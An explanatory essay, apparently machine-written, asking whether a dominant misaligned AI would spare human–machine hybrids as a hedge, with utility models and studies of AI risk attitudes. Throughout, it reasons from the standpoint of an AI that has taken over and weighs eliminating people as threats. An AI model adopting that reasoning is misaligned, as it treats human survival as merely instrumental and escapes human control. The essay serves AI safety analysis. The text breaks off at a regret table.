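# Whether a Dominant AI Would Reserve Resources for Weaker Human–Machine Hybrids

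## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that an AI with complete power over people, and no concern for them, would still have a selfish reason to leave them some resources. The AI might meet a danger it had not foreseen. Minds unlike its own might survive that danger, or notice it in time, and so save whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The AI gives up very little by leaving such minds alone, and if the chance of rescue is worth more to it than what it gives up, leaving them alone serves its own goals better. Most published versions of the argument concern humanity in general, but the same reasoning applies, with changes, to hybrids, which are systems in which human minds and machines work as one.

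In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Heylighen (2026) retells it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the AI keeps converting sand, water, air and human beings until the whole universe is paperclips. Suppose that this AI already controls the solar system. It has taken apart Mercury and most of the asteroids, and it reaches a habitat near Mars where 100,000 hybrids live. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that keeping one person alive in space takes at least ten tons of material. At ten tons each, the habitat weighs a million tons, less than one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the mass of the Earth. The AI can turn the habitat into paperclips or leave it where it is. Nobody can stop it, and the hybrids' pleas have no effect on its decision.

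### The terms

The paperclip maker is a dominant AI, meaning an AI, or a coalition of AIs acting as one, that no other party on Earth can force to do anything. It "wants" paperclips in the sense that it picks whichever action it expects to yield the most of them. Paperclips have final value for it, which means it pursues them for their own sake. Ore, energy and its own continued operation have instrumental value, as means to paperclips. Bostrom held that some instrumental values, such as survival, are "convergent" because they help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes him on this point but also cites Gallow, who doubts it and thinks randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards such choices, not guarantee them. If Bostrom is roughly right, the case for sparing the settlement does not depend on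 paperclips, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to guard against its own breakdown.

A hybrid joins human minds to machines and is, by definition, less capable than the dominant AI. It may be a person with a brain implant that passes signals between neurons and a computer, an uploaded mind (a software copy of somebody's brain) joined to other programs, or a team of people and AI systems who work together so closely that they function as a single agent. J. C. R. Licklider wrote of "man-computer symbiosis" in the mid-20th century, and Elon Musk later proposed merging with machines as a way for humanity to stay relevant. According to an article in The Conversation on Musk's proposal, the brain probably wouldn't have much to add for long. People might at first fill gaps where algorithms do badly, such as decisions that depend on context, but each improvement in the technology would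 leave less reason to include them. The case for sparing hybrids requires less than Musk's proposal, since it needs them to contribute only when something has gone badly wrong.

The claim is that a reserve would be a good hedge for the dominant AI. The reserve is the share of matter, energy, space or computing power that the AI leaves to hybrids. To hedge is to give something up in order to be better off if the main plan fails.

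A hedge is good if it raises expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a factory run has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and a 10% chance of producing none. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. The AI can install a backup generator that saves half of the runs that would otherwise fail, but this reduces the output of a successful run by 20 paperclips. Success now has a probability of 0.95 and yields 980, so the expected value is 0.95 × 980 = 931. The AI therefore installs the generator, even though in most runs the 20 paperclips will be wasted. If the generator saved only one failing run in a hundred, the expected value would be 0.901 × 980, or about 883, and the AI would do better without it. In the argument about the settlement, the hybrids play the role of the generator.

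### Where the argument comes from

People have been writing messages to future AIs since at least 2007. According to Turchin, J. Storrs Hall opened the book *Beyond AI* that year with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences, and Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its world was real. Turchin's own message dates from 2017, and its 2021 version offers around forty independent arguments. He concedes that many are weak but hopes at least one will work. One argument, that a mature AI may find a use for people that a younger one cannot see, is an earlier version of the claim examined here. Turchin put the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%.

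He wrote mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent and that people could still switch off. A dominant AI is past that stage, so human resistance no longer gives it a reason for restraint. It may still have reasons based on its own ignorance.

In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller addressed an open letter to a future superintelligence. They drew on Turchin, and one of their many arguments was option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter, widened the plea from humanity to the living Earth, and added an argument closer to hedging. Humans may process information in ways that differ from the AI's and complement them, so the AI might find it useful to keep a diversity of cognitive approaches. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence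 Kill Us?* (2023), James Miller wrote that humanity's best hope under an unaligned AI is the practical benefit to the AI of preserving humans, and he put the overall chance of human survival between ten and forty percent.

The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody stated the hedge most plainly in 2025, writing that an AI might keep a small human population as caretakers. These people could improvise repairs if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse knocked out its machines. The essayist thinks the scenario is unlikely.

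### Neither kindness nor trade

Two other reasons why an AI might leave people resources are easy to confuse with this one. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls them care and exchange. Care depends on the AI's alignment, α, which is the weight it puts on human welfare. Exchange depends on its independence, θ, which is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps when people contribute nothing. An AI with α = 0 gives people at most a fraction 1 − θ of resources, and only in exchange for what they supply. Once θ reaches 1 and people can no longer harm its interests, such an AI loses by leaving them anything.

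The paperclip maker has α = 0, and its factories run without help. A defender of the hedge accepts this for an ordinary day, but argues that in some possible futures the factories have stopped and the AI cannot restart them. In Mohseni's terms, θ averaged over all possible futures is therefore slightly below 1.

This still differs from ordinary trade, in which a partner delivers something now and can threaten to stop. The hybrids in the habitat deliver nothing, have made no agreement, and may not know that they are a hedge. The AI alone decides how much to leave them, and it can change the amount whenever its estimates change.

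The AI must also have a reason to reserve resources for hybrids, even if they need only a small share. The *Resources for Chapter 5* page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) lists the hope that people will be useful trading partners separately from the hope that an AI with a big universe to use will just leave them alone. Mohseni replies to the second hope that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people but gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. The hedging argument is an attempt to supply that reason.

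### Six premises

For the AI to spare the settlement on these grounds, all of the following must hold.

1. The AI can fail in ways it has not foreseen.
2. Hybrids would survive some of those failures, or notice them in time.
3. Their survival would then serve the AI's goals.
4. Nothing cheaper gives the AI the same protection.
5. Keeping hybrids adds no danger larger than the one they guard against.
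6. The AI goes on reasoning this way.

An unforeseen kind of failure means an unknown risk, a danger the AI has not thought of, as opposed to one it can name but cannot assign a firm probability. A. Nobody's example of solar flares does not qualify, since an AI that can name a flare can build shielding. The behavior of other superintelligences is a better candidate. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) points out that an AI might have to run all of another superintelligence's reasoning to predict it, so each would often be unable to foresee what the other does. A dominant AI has no rival on Earth, but it may have distant offshoots, and Chakrabarti notes that the speed of light limits control over them and that their goals may drift. Turchin adds the risk that an AI rewriting itself will produce a successor with flawed goals.

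Hybrids could outlive the AI and still be useless to it as a hedge, because they might be glad the paperclip factories had stopped and leave them idle. A. Nobody's answer is that people who rely on the AI for food, comfort and safety will repair it for their own sake. That works only if they are worse off without the AI than with it and are able to repair it.

The most direct objection is to the fourth premise. A substitute is anything else that would give the AI the protection hybrids are meant to give, such as its own backups or AIs of a different design. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for argument's sake that diverse perspectives help even a superintelligence, but say it could design AI minds that are far more diverse than humans and use much less energy. A. Nobody almost concedes this point, saying that people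 would at best be an extra layer on top of the AI's own systems. Mohseni gives a precedent, though it concerns labour rather than insurance. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

*The Veto Variable* treats humans as a danger to an AI with any goal. Turchin thinks the danger shrinks with time, because human weapons could not threaten an AI with its own indestructible infrastructure. A. Nobody is less sure, and suspects that a ruthless optimiser might not tolerate even a negligible threat. Refusing to tolerate any threat would be a mistake by the AI's own standards if doing without the hedge were riskier, so the dispute is over which of two small probabilities is larger.

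Turchin advises the AI to put off irreversible acts at least until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. An AI that followed this advice could then reconsider whether to reserve resources. Heylighen raises a more basic objection. He argues that the real world contains too many interacting variables for any physical computer to work out a complete utility function (a formula that scores every outcome), and that a vastly intelligent mind with one fixed goal is therefore unrealistic. If he is right, the kind of AI that the argument is meant to persuade is unlikely to exist, and much of the fear that prompted the argument is unfounded.

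The small amount of resources a reserve needs helps with some of these premises much more than with others. If sparing the settlement reduces the AI's output by one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, a chance of rescue only slightly above one in 10<sup>15</sup> would justify it. Unforeseen failure, survival and usefulness can therefore each be quite improbable. But if the AI would keep a substitute anyway, and that substitute covers the same failures, hybrids add nothing and even a tiny loss of output is too much. Turchin's own accounting has no term for substitutes. He adds up what the AI gains from preserving people (from pleasing the possible owners of a simulation, from other instrumental uses, from honouring tacit bargains) and subtracts the value of ending the risk they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. The total must stay above zero at every moment of the AI's existence.

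### What changes when the weaker party is a hybrid

The letters to future AIs are mostly about ordinary people, although Turchin does suggest that an AI might use uploaded humans as internal modules. Four of the six premises depend on whom the AI spares. The other two, whether the AI can fail in unforeseen ways and whether it will keep reasoning in the same way, depend only on the AI itself.

A hybrid is less certain to survive a disaster that disables machines, because it is partly a machine. A. Nobody's caretakers are useful because such a disaster may leave brains untouched. The risk for hybrids is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate systems together. A pulse that burns out the AI's circuits could also destroy the hardware on which an upload runs, and an upload serving as one of the AI's modules would fail along with the AI. Someone with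 an implant might lose the implant and live. A human–AI team would lose its software, but its human members would carry on as ordinary people.

A hybrid may notice errors that an AI alone would miss. The Conversation's article describes image-recognition systems that misclassify a picture after a change of less than 1%, which might not fool a person. A hybrid keeps that advantage only if its human part still checks the machine's output.

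Hybrids would be more useful than unaided people for restarting an industry that spans the solar system. Unaided people could hardly do it, but a hybrid might be able to read the AI's records and operate its equipment.

However, instead of hybrids, the AI could keep machines of a different design or ordinary humans, who share no circuits with it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that human–AI chess teams play better than a lone human but worse than a lone AI, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI alone. These results are evidence against using hybrids as everyday advisers. They are weaker evidence against keeping hybrids as a hedge, because a hedge has to be right when the AI is wrong, and average scores don't show how often hybrids are.

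A hybrid that understands the AI's systems well enough to repair them may also understand them well enough to sabotage them or build a rival. The AI therefore cannot simply pick the most capable hybrids as its hedge, because hybrids that are better able to rescue it may also be better able to harm it.

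## When does setting resources aside raise the AI's expected success?

The paperclip maker only had to decide whether to install a backup generator of a fixed size. A reserve can be any size, so the AI must also decide how much to leave. This is easiest to work out for a danger that the AI can identify and assign a probability. Suppose the AI is about to install a new version of itself and finds in testing a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that would stop every factory for good unless somebody outside the system restarts them.

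Suppose also that the AI's utility is linear, so that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. The AI is then risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between getting ten paperclips for sure and flipping a coin for twenty or none. It won't accept fewer paperclips on average just to reduce risk, but it will still use resources for protection if that saves more paperclips on average than those resources would otherwise have produced.

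### The best share

A simple model needs five quantities:

- s, the share of its resources that the AI leaves to hybrids
- q, the probability that the AI fails
- r, the best chance hybrids could have of restoring it, however large the reserve
- k, the share at which they reach about 63% of that best chance
- v, the fraction of what the AI wanted that a restoration recovers

With a reserve of size s, hybrids restore a failed AI with probability r(1 − e<sup>−s/k</sup>). This chance rises steeply at first and then levels off, reaching 95% of r when s is three times k. The AI's expected success, as a fraction of a perfect run with no reserve, is

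E(s) = (1 − q)(1 − s) + q·v·r·(1 − e<sup>−s/k</sup>).

The first term covers the case where nothing goes wrong and the AI gets everything except what it left to the hybrids. The second covers the case where the AI fails, then gets back the fraction v if the hybrids succeed and nothing if they don't.

A slightly larger reserve lowers the first term at the rate 1 − q and raises the second at the rate (q·v·r/k)·e<sup>−s/k</sup>. The AI should enlarge the reserve until the two rates are equal, which happens at

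s* = k·ln[q·v·r / (k(1 − q))].

If the bracket is below 1, even the first gram costs more than it returns, and the best share is zero.

If q = 0.0001, v = 0.5, r = 0.1 and k = 0.00000001, the bracket is about 500, its natural logarithm is about 6.2, and the best share is about 6 parts in 100 million. By reserving that share, the AI gives up about 0.06 millionths of its output, while the chance of rescue adds about 5 millionths to its expected success. The gain is about 80 times the loss, but the AI's expected success rises only from 0.9999 to about 0.999905.

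### Which inputs matter

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them, but changing them one at a time shows which ones affect the answer.

| Change to the example | Best share (parts in 100 million) | Net gain in expected success (parts in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| q = 0.001 | 8.5 | 49.9 |
| q = 0.00001 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| q = 0.0000001 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
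| v = 1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| k = 0.000000001 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| k = 0.0000001 | 39 | 4.5 |
| k = 0.000001 | 161 | 2.4 |
| k = 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the reserve depends mostly on k, which measures how much the hybrids need before they become useful. The other three inputs affect the size almost entirely through the logarithm of their product, q·v·r, so a tenfold change in the product changes the best share only modestly. The product has a much larger effect on the reserve's value, and it determines whether the AI keeps a reserve at all. In the example, the AI would keep one unless the product fell about 500-fold, which would happen if q alone fell to one in five million.

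The best share rises with the hybrids' needs up to a point, then falls to zero. It is largest when k equals q·v·r/(1 − q) divided by e (about 2.718), and it then equals k. In the example, this maximum is 1.8 parts in a million. Even if the hybrids were certain to restore everything, a linear AI facing a single risk of one in 10,000 would reserve at most 37 parts in a million for them.

The model leaves out several things that could reverse the result. It assumes that any amount of resources helps a little, but a real settlement has a minimum size. If a workable settlement took up more than about 5 parts in a million of the AI's resources, the AI would do better without it. The value of r should also count only the rescues that the AI's own backups would have missed. The model also treats hybrids as harmless. On average they recover only v·r, or 5%, of what a failure destroys. If their presence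 raised the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to more than about 1.05 in 10,000, the AI would be worse off for keeping them.

A recurring risk makes the reserve much more valuable. Suppose the AI runs the same risk q every century, and any failure that nobody repairs is final. Over a long enough future, such a failure is almost certain. If hybrids restore the AI with probability ρ each time, its expected future output V satisfies

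V = (1 − q)(1 − s + V) + q·v·ρ·V,

and so V = (1 − q)(1 − s) / [q(1 − v·ρ)]. Here q scales the total but has no effect on the best share, which becomes approximately k·ln[v·r / (k(1 − v·r))], or 15 parts in 100 million. The gain is now about 5% of everything the AI will ever make, and the ceiling on the share rises to just under 2%. This assumes that the hybrids themselves last and stay capable the whole time, which is a lot to ask.

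### Why the case is not about spreading bets

A linear AI has no reason to keep hybrids merely because their fortunes differ from its own. Owning fifty companies instead of one makes an investor safer because the fifty are unlikely to fail together, but a linear AI cares only about the average outcome. Suppose one factory design makes 1,000 paperclips per ton of ore on average, another makes 999, and the two break down independently. Dividing the ore between them would make the total more predictable, but the AI would still send every ton to the better design. If the averages were equal, it would not care how the ore was divided.

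In the worked example, the first ton that the AI leaves to hybrids adds 500 times as much expected success as it would in a factory. Later tons add less and less, because the hybrids' chance of a rescue levels off. The AI adds to the reserve until another ton would add more in a factory, then puts the rest into factories. The diminishing returns come entirely from what hybrids can do with resources, since the AI's preferences are linear. If the hybrids' chance of a rescue rose in a straight line until it reached r, the AI would fund them all the way to that point or not at all.

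An AI whose utility is linear in paperclips may still value resources more at some levels than at others. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a terminal catastrophe. An agent close to running out has reason to guard its last supplies even if its final goal is linear, but an AI that owns most of the solar system is far from that point.

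### When each extra paperclip is worth less

Many agents get less from each additional unit of what they want. Their utility function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, and this makes them risk-averse: they prefer a sure ten to a coin flip for twenty or none. If u(x) is the utility of achieving a fraction x of the goal, the best share is very nearly

s* = k·ln[q·r·(u(v) − u(0)) / (k(1 − q)·u′(1))],

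where u′(1) is the slope at full success, the value of the last bit of output.

A concave utility function strengthens the case for a reserve in two ways. The AI gives up its least valuable output, so it loses less utility by setting resources aside, and recovering half of what it wanted is worth more than half of full success. With a square-root function, for example, half the paperclips give 71% of the utility, and the last paperclip is worth half as much as the average one.

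Economists have known since the 1980s that risk aversion does not always make an agent spend more on prevention. Prevention normally uses up resources even when it fails, which makes the worst outcome worse. This does not happen in the model, because an AI whose factories have all stopped has no output left to give up.

A bounded utility function levels off towards a maximum that no quantity of paperclips can exceed. For example, u(x) = 1 − e<sup>−20x</sup>, where x is the AI's share of resources, is almost flat well before the AI has everything. An AI with this function would therefore lose almost no utility by giving up a small share of the total.

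Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but it makes ruin much worse. Its best-known use is the Kelly rule, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956 and which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each of twenty even-money bets, staking everything each time gives the highest average result, 38 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the one-in-27,000 chance of winning every bet, and otherwise the gambler ends with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes 20% of their current wealth each time and typically gains about 50% overall. An AI with linear utility would stake everything. A long future wouldn't change that, because the expected value it maximises already includes the growth that ruin would destroy.

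The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with logarithmic utility would find every option infinitely bad if any chance of total ruin remained. To avoid this, we assume that an unrepaired failure still leaves the AI with a millionth of what it wanted. With the other inputs unchanged, the four functions compare as follows.

| Utility function | Best share (parts in 100 million) | Smallest q at which a reserve pays |
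|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.2 | 1 in 5 million |
| Square root | 7.3 | 1 in 14 million |
| Logarithmic | 9.5 | 1 in 130 million |
| Bounded, 1 − e<sup>−20x</sup> | 24 | 1 in 240 trillion |

The best share to reserve grows at most fourfold, but the minimum probability of failure that justifies a reserve is tens of millions of times lower with the bounded utility function than with the linear one. If defenders of the hedge can show only that failure is barely possible, their argument is therefore more likely to succeed for an AI with bounded utility.

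An AI with bounded utility cares about little except avoiding ruin. It would gain almost nothing by keeping the reserved resources for itself, so its decision depends on whether hybrids prevent more failures than they cause. In the example, it would tolerate hybrids that made failure more likely by up to about a ninth, compared with a twentieth for the linear AI. If they raised the risk further, it would want to remove them, even if that took far more resources than leaving them alone.

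### Proposals to make AIs risk-averse

Whether a dominant AI would have a concave utility function may depend on what people build before it takes over. Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011) proposed such preferences for early systems whose designers could not yet specify exactly what they wanted. The fullest recent case is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who want companies to train AIs so that a misaligned one would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on seizing power.

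One recommended utility function is u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the AI accepts or refuses the same bets however rich it is. Suppose the AI has α = 0.01 and a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about bets of around $1,000, but an offer of $3.94 million is still enough. An AI with linear utility and the same chance of success would want more than half the universe.

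Forethought accepts that offering an AI a salary fails if the AI is almost sure a rebellion would succeed. A dominant AI has already won, so nobody can make it that offer. Its utility function might still matter, if that function survived the takeover. At α = 0.01, $2,000 worth of resources gives all but two billionths of the maximum utility. An AI like that would have almost no use for the rest of the solar system except as protection. Hybrids could be valuable to it without being able to restart all its industry, since a single working factory might be enough.

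Forethought thinks a superintelligence might keep preferences that look this foolish. An agent with this function meets the standard consistency conditions of decision theory, so nobody can drain its money through a series of trades that each look good to it. If it would turn down each of a set of independent bets, it would also turn down the whole set. These points remove some reasons for abandoning the function, but they don't show that an AI able to rewrite itself would keep it.

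A cautious AI is not necessarily gentle. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. The paperclip maker doesn't care about welfare, but it could similarly try to eliminate hybrids because they pose a risk to its goal.

Companies can safely train AIs only on small gambles, so the proposal also depends on whether the caution learned on them carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and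 worse answers, and 39% after adjusting the model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues call this partial success and say it is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a character instead. They wrote twelve short first-person accounts of an agent with α = 0.01 and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if the account were always in front of them. The training situations were open-ended and never used the test's menu of options with explicit odds. When the researchers changed the test's form, for instance by removing the menu or making the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for methods that trained directly on the test's format. On Gemma, those methods did as well as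 character training or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing good bets close to the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, a bad trait in an AI meant to protect itself against distant dangers.

### How current models treat risk

Many leading models, as released, are close to risk-neutral in simple tests. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15, and recorded the sure amount at which each model switched. A score of about 9.5 counts as perfectly risk-neutral. OpenAI's full-size models have moved closer to that mark over time: GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The models' written reasoning suggests that older models usually worked out the expected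 value too, but more often chose against it because of details in the story.

Larger sums made the leading models more cautious. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from accepting about 5% less than the average to about 15% less, and GPT-5.6 went from neutral to about 8% less. Attaching a consequence to the tokens, such as extra computing power for the model, usually had the same effect. It's unclear whether this caution would keep growing at the scale of a solar system, or whether the models were just repeating what people say about large sums of money.

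Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models, and was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than a gamble that averaged 45. It explained that oversight catches its errors, including some it cannot detect itself. A dominant AI would have to reason in a very similar way to see any use in hybrids. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be the real cause of a choice, and Opus 5 was describing oversight by people who could overrule it.

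In a pension scenario, the same model compared compound growth rates, as Kelly's rule would. The risky fund grew faster, at 6.9% a year against 6%, but Opus 5 chose the safe one because pensioners depend on fixed payments. A utility function more sharply concave than the logarithm would also favour the safe fund. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused many of the questions, which Mikaelson and colleagues describe as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals are weak evidence of that, since their rate in the autonomy scenario fell from 89% to 1% when the sure option came first.

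Other studies find more aversion. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), every model required a higher expected return to take on more risk, but how much higher varied widely. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models across three tasks and finds that all of them grow more cautious as they rate a situation riskier, but some are more cautious than others at the same level of risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Mikaelson and colleagues also found some aversion in almost every model when they averaged over all their scenarios, so the studies disagree mostly about how much aversion there is.

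None of this evidence closely matches the decision about the settlement. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds and say that very small chances of extreme outcomes still need study. A reserve is a bet on such a chance. The models also answered questions about hypothetical gambles, and their answers may not predict what they would do with real resources.

A dominant AI is also unlikely to be typical of the AIs that people build. If Forethought is right, a risk-averse AI takes the payment unless it is very sure of winning, so an AI that took a gamble to gain power was probably close to risk-neutral. Such an AI would then be least likely to have the bounded function, which makes a reserve easiest to justify.

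## Does ignorance of the risks strengthen the case?

The AI in the worked example had found its fault in testing and knew the odds were one in 10,000. Dangers that no test has found strengthen the case for a reserve only if the AI has more reason to expect unknown help from hybrids than unknown harm. Defenders of the reserve, who care more about these dangers, tend to think that the less the AI knows about what could stop its factories, the more it should want something to fall back on. But ignorance alone doesn't give the AI a reason to expect more help than harm.

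### Three degrees of ignorance

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes urn A as holding 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B as holding 100 balls in unknown proportions. Somebody drawing from A knows the odds, while somebody drawing from B knows the two possible colours but has no firm probability for either. Economists call the situation with urn B Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Unawareness is different. If a third urn had a wasp in it, a person who expected only balls could not give the wasp even a vague probability, because the possibility had not occurred to them.

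Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could factor it into a decision without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, were unaware of it in this sense, but somebody who forgets to think about health when choosing a career also counts as unaware. The terms vary between fields. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list "unknowledge", "unforeseen contingencies" and "bolts from the blue" among the names for similar ideas, and writers on entrepreneurship use "Knightian uncertainty" for them. Here "Knightian uncertainty" covers only dangers the AI can name, and an "unknown risk" is one it is unaware of.

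### What a superintelligence would still not know

A superintelligence would face Knightian uncertainty. It could identify the danger that a distant offshoot might turn against it, but it would have no similar cases from which to estimate the odds.

Whether a dominant AI would also be unaware of important dangers depends on what causes unawareness. Ben_West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that much of it is unfinished thinking. People already have the relevant facts but haven't yet put them together, like a chess player who blunders by taking a pawn without noticing that a knight is pinned. More computation fixes this, and a thinker can estimate how much unawareness remains from how often its conclusions have changed so far. The chess program Stockfish, for example, searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

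Let v be the AI's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected square of the change in that estimate from further thought. If the AI cannot predict which way the estimate will move, the chance that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking is at most 1/(1 + v²/R). When v is three times √R, the chance is at most 10%.

For the settlement near Mars, v is tiny. Suppose that converting it looks better by one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the AI's output, and that more thought would typically move this estimate by one part in a trillion. The bound is then 99.9999%, which gives almost no assurance. The AI would have to think about hybrids very thoroughly before it could be confident that removing them was worthwhile. It would need to think just as thoroughly to be confident that a small apparent gain from keeping them was real.

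More thought can show the AI what follows from its information, but it cannot reveal a fact that the AI has never observed, and Ben_West does not claim that the information will be good. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs do well because new positions resemble the ones they trained on, whereas the real future may not resemble the past. Ben_West replied that the bound holds regardless but agreed that the estimate of R could be worse.

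Learning more also does not always leave less to learn. Karni and Vierø (2014) point out in *Awareness of Unawareness* that fewer regions remained unknown as explorers mapped the Earth, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA gave scientists reason to think they were more ignorant than they had believed. A superintelligence's discoveries could have either effect.

The AI might also fail to recognize its own ignorance. The philosophy professor in Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate, but can accept that a student may be right about some point of interpretation. Schwitzgebel thinks people could probably design a superintelligence with the same attitude, which would try its plans on a small scale and seek agreement before doing anything disruptive. Such an AI would probably leave the settlement alone. But he is describing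 an AI that people should aim to build, whereas the paperclip maker took Mercury apart without seeking anyone's agreement. Even a humble AI might not need hybrids to stay humble. The professor can stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees, and Schwitzgebel suggests that a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence.

### An AI that is wrong about its own goals

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Suppose that during the paperclip maker's training, its output and its trainers' approval always rose together. It may now describe itself as wanting paperclips when it has actually learned to seek approval. Mikaelson and colleagues warned that a current model's explanation of a choice may not be the real cause, and a more powerful AI could have the same problem. If the paperclip maker wanted approval all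 along, turning the last hybrids into paperclips would defeat its goal.

This kind of ignorance seems to favour people. The trainers were human, and few of them wanted humanity gone, so a goal the AI has misread is more likely to involve people's survival than their removal. But the AI might have learned to value being left alone, in which case hybrids would be worse for it than it thinks.

The AI would also struggle to weigh the possibilities. If it is 99% sure that it wants paperclips and gives a 1% chance to wanting approval, it has to decide how many paperclips one approving person is worth, and neither goal provides a way to compare them. An AI that can inspect its own workings might resolve the uncertainty. And if the goal it misread concerned human beings, that goal might cover a person with an implant but not an uploaded mind, so ordinary people would be the safer choice. In any case,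 this reason for a reserve differs from the hedge, because it would make hybrids part of what the AI wants, whether or not they could ever rescue it.

### Choosing without odds

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome. Two well-known decision rules do not require choosing a single set of probabilities, and both at first seem to favour the reserve.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from how people bet on Ellsberg's urns. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball, people are indifferent between black and red but prefer to bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to guess. No single probability explains this. Preferring A for black implies that urn B is less than half black, and preferring A for red implies that it is less than half red. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person considers a whole set C of probability distributions and values each action f by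 the worst of them:

value of f = minimum over P in C of E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)],

where u is utility and E<sub>P</sub> is the expected value under distribution P. This is maxmin expected utility. If somebody thinks that urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour has a worst-case value of $30, against $50 for urn A.

Maxmin can also make hedging attractive. Half a bet on black and half a bet on red pays $50 whatever urn B contains, so splitting the bet raises its value from $30 to $50. A linear AI with firm probabilities has no reason to spread its bets, as the previous section explained, but one that follows maxmin sometimes does. However, the theorem Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 shows only that an agent with certain preferences, including an aversion to uncertainty, will follow maxmin, not that a paperclip maker would have those preferences.

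The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the other rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An action's regret is how much less it yields than the best available action would have yielded in the same circumstances. The agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, gives an example with three actions and three possible states of the world. The first action pays $10, $10 or $2, depending on the state; the second pays $1, $30 or $1; and the third pays $4, $18 or $7. Their largest regrets are $20, $9 and $12, so the agent picks the second action, even though its worst payoff is the lowest of the three.

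Suppose the AI's success is worth 100 if all goes well, and that hybrids use up 1.

| | No hidden danger | Hidden danger that hybrids can cure | Hidden danger that hybrids cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result if the AI keeps hybrids | 99 | 60 | 0 |
| Result if it converts them | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Regret if it keeps them | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Regret if it converts them | 0 | 60 | 0 |

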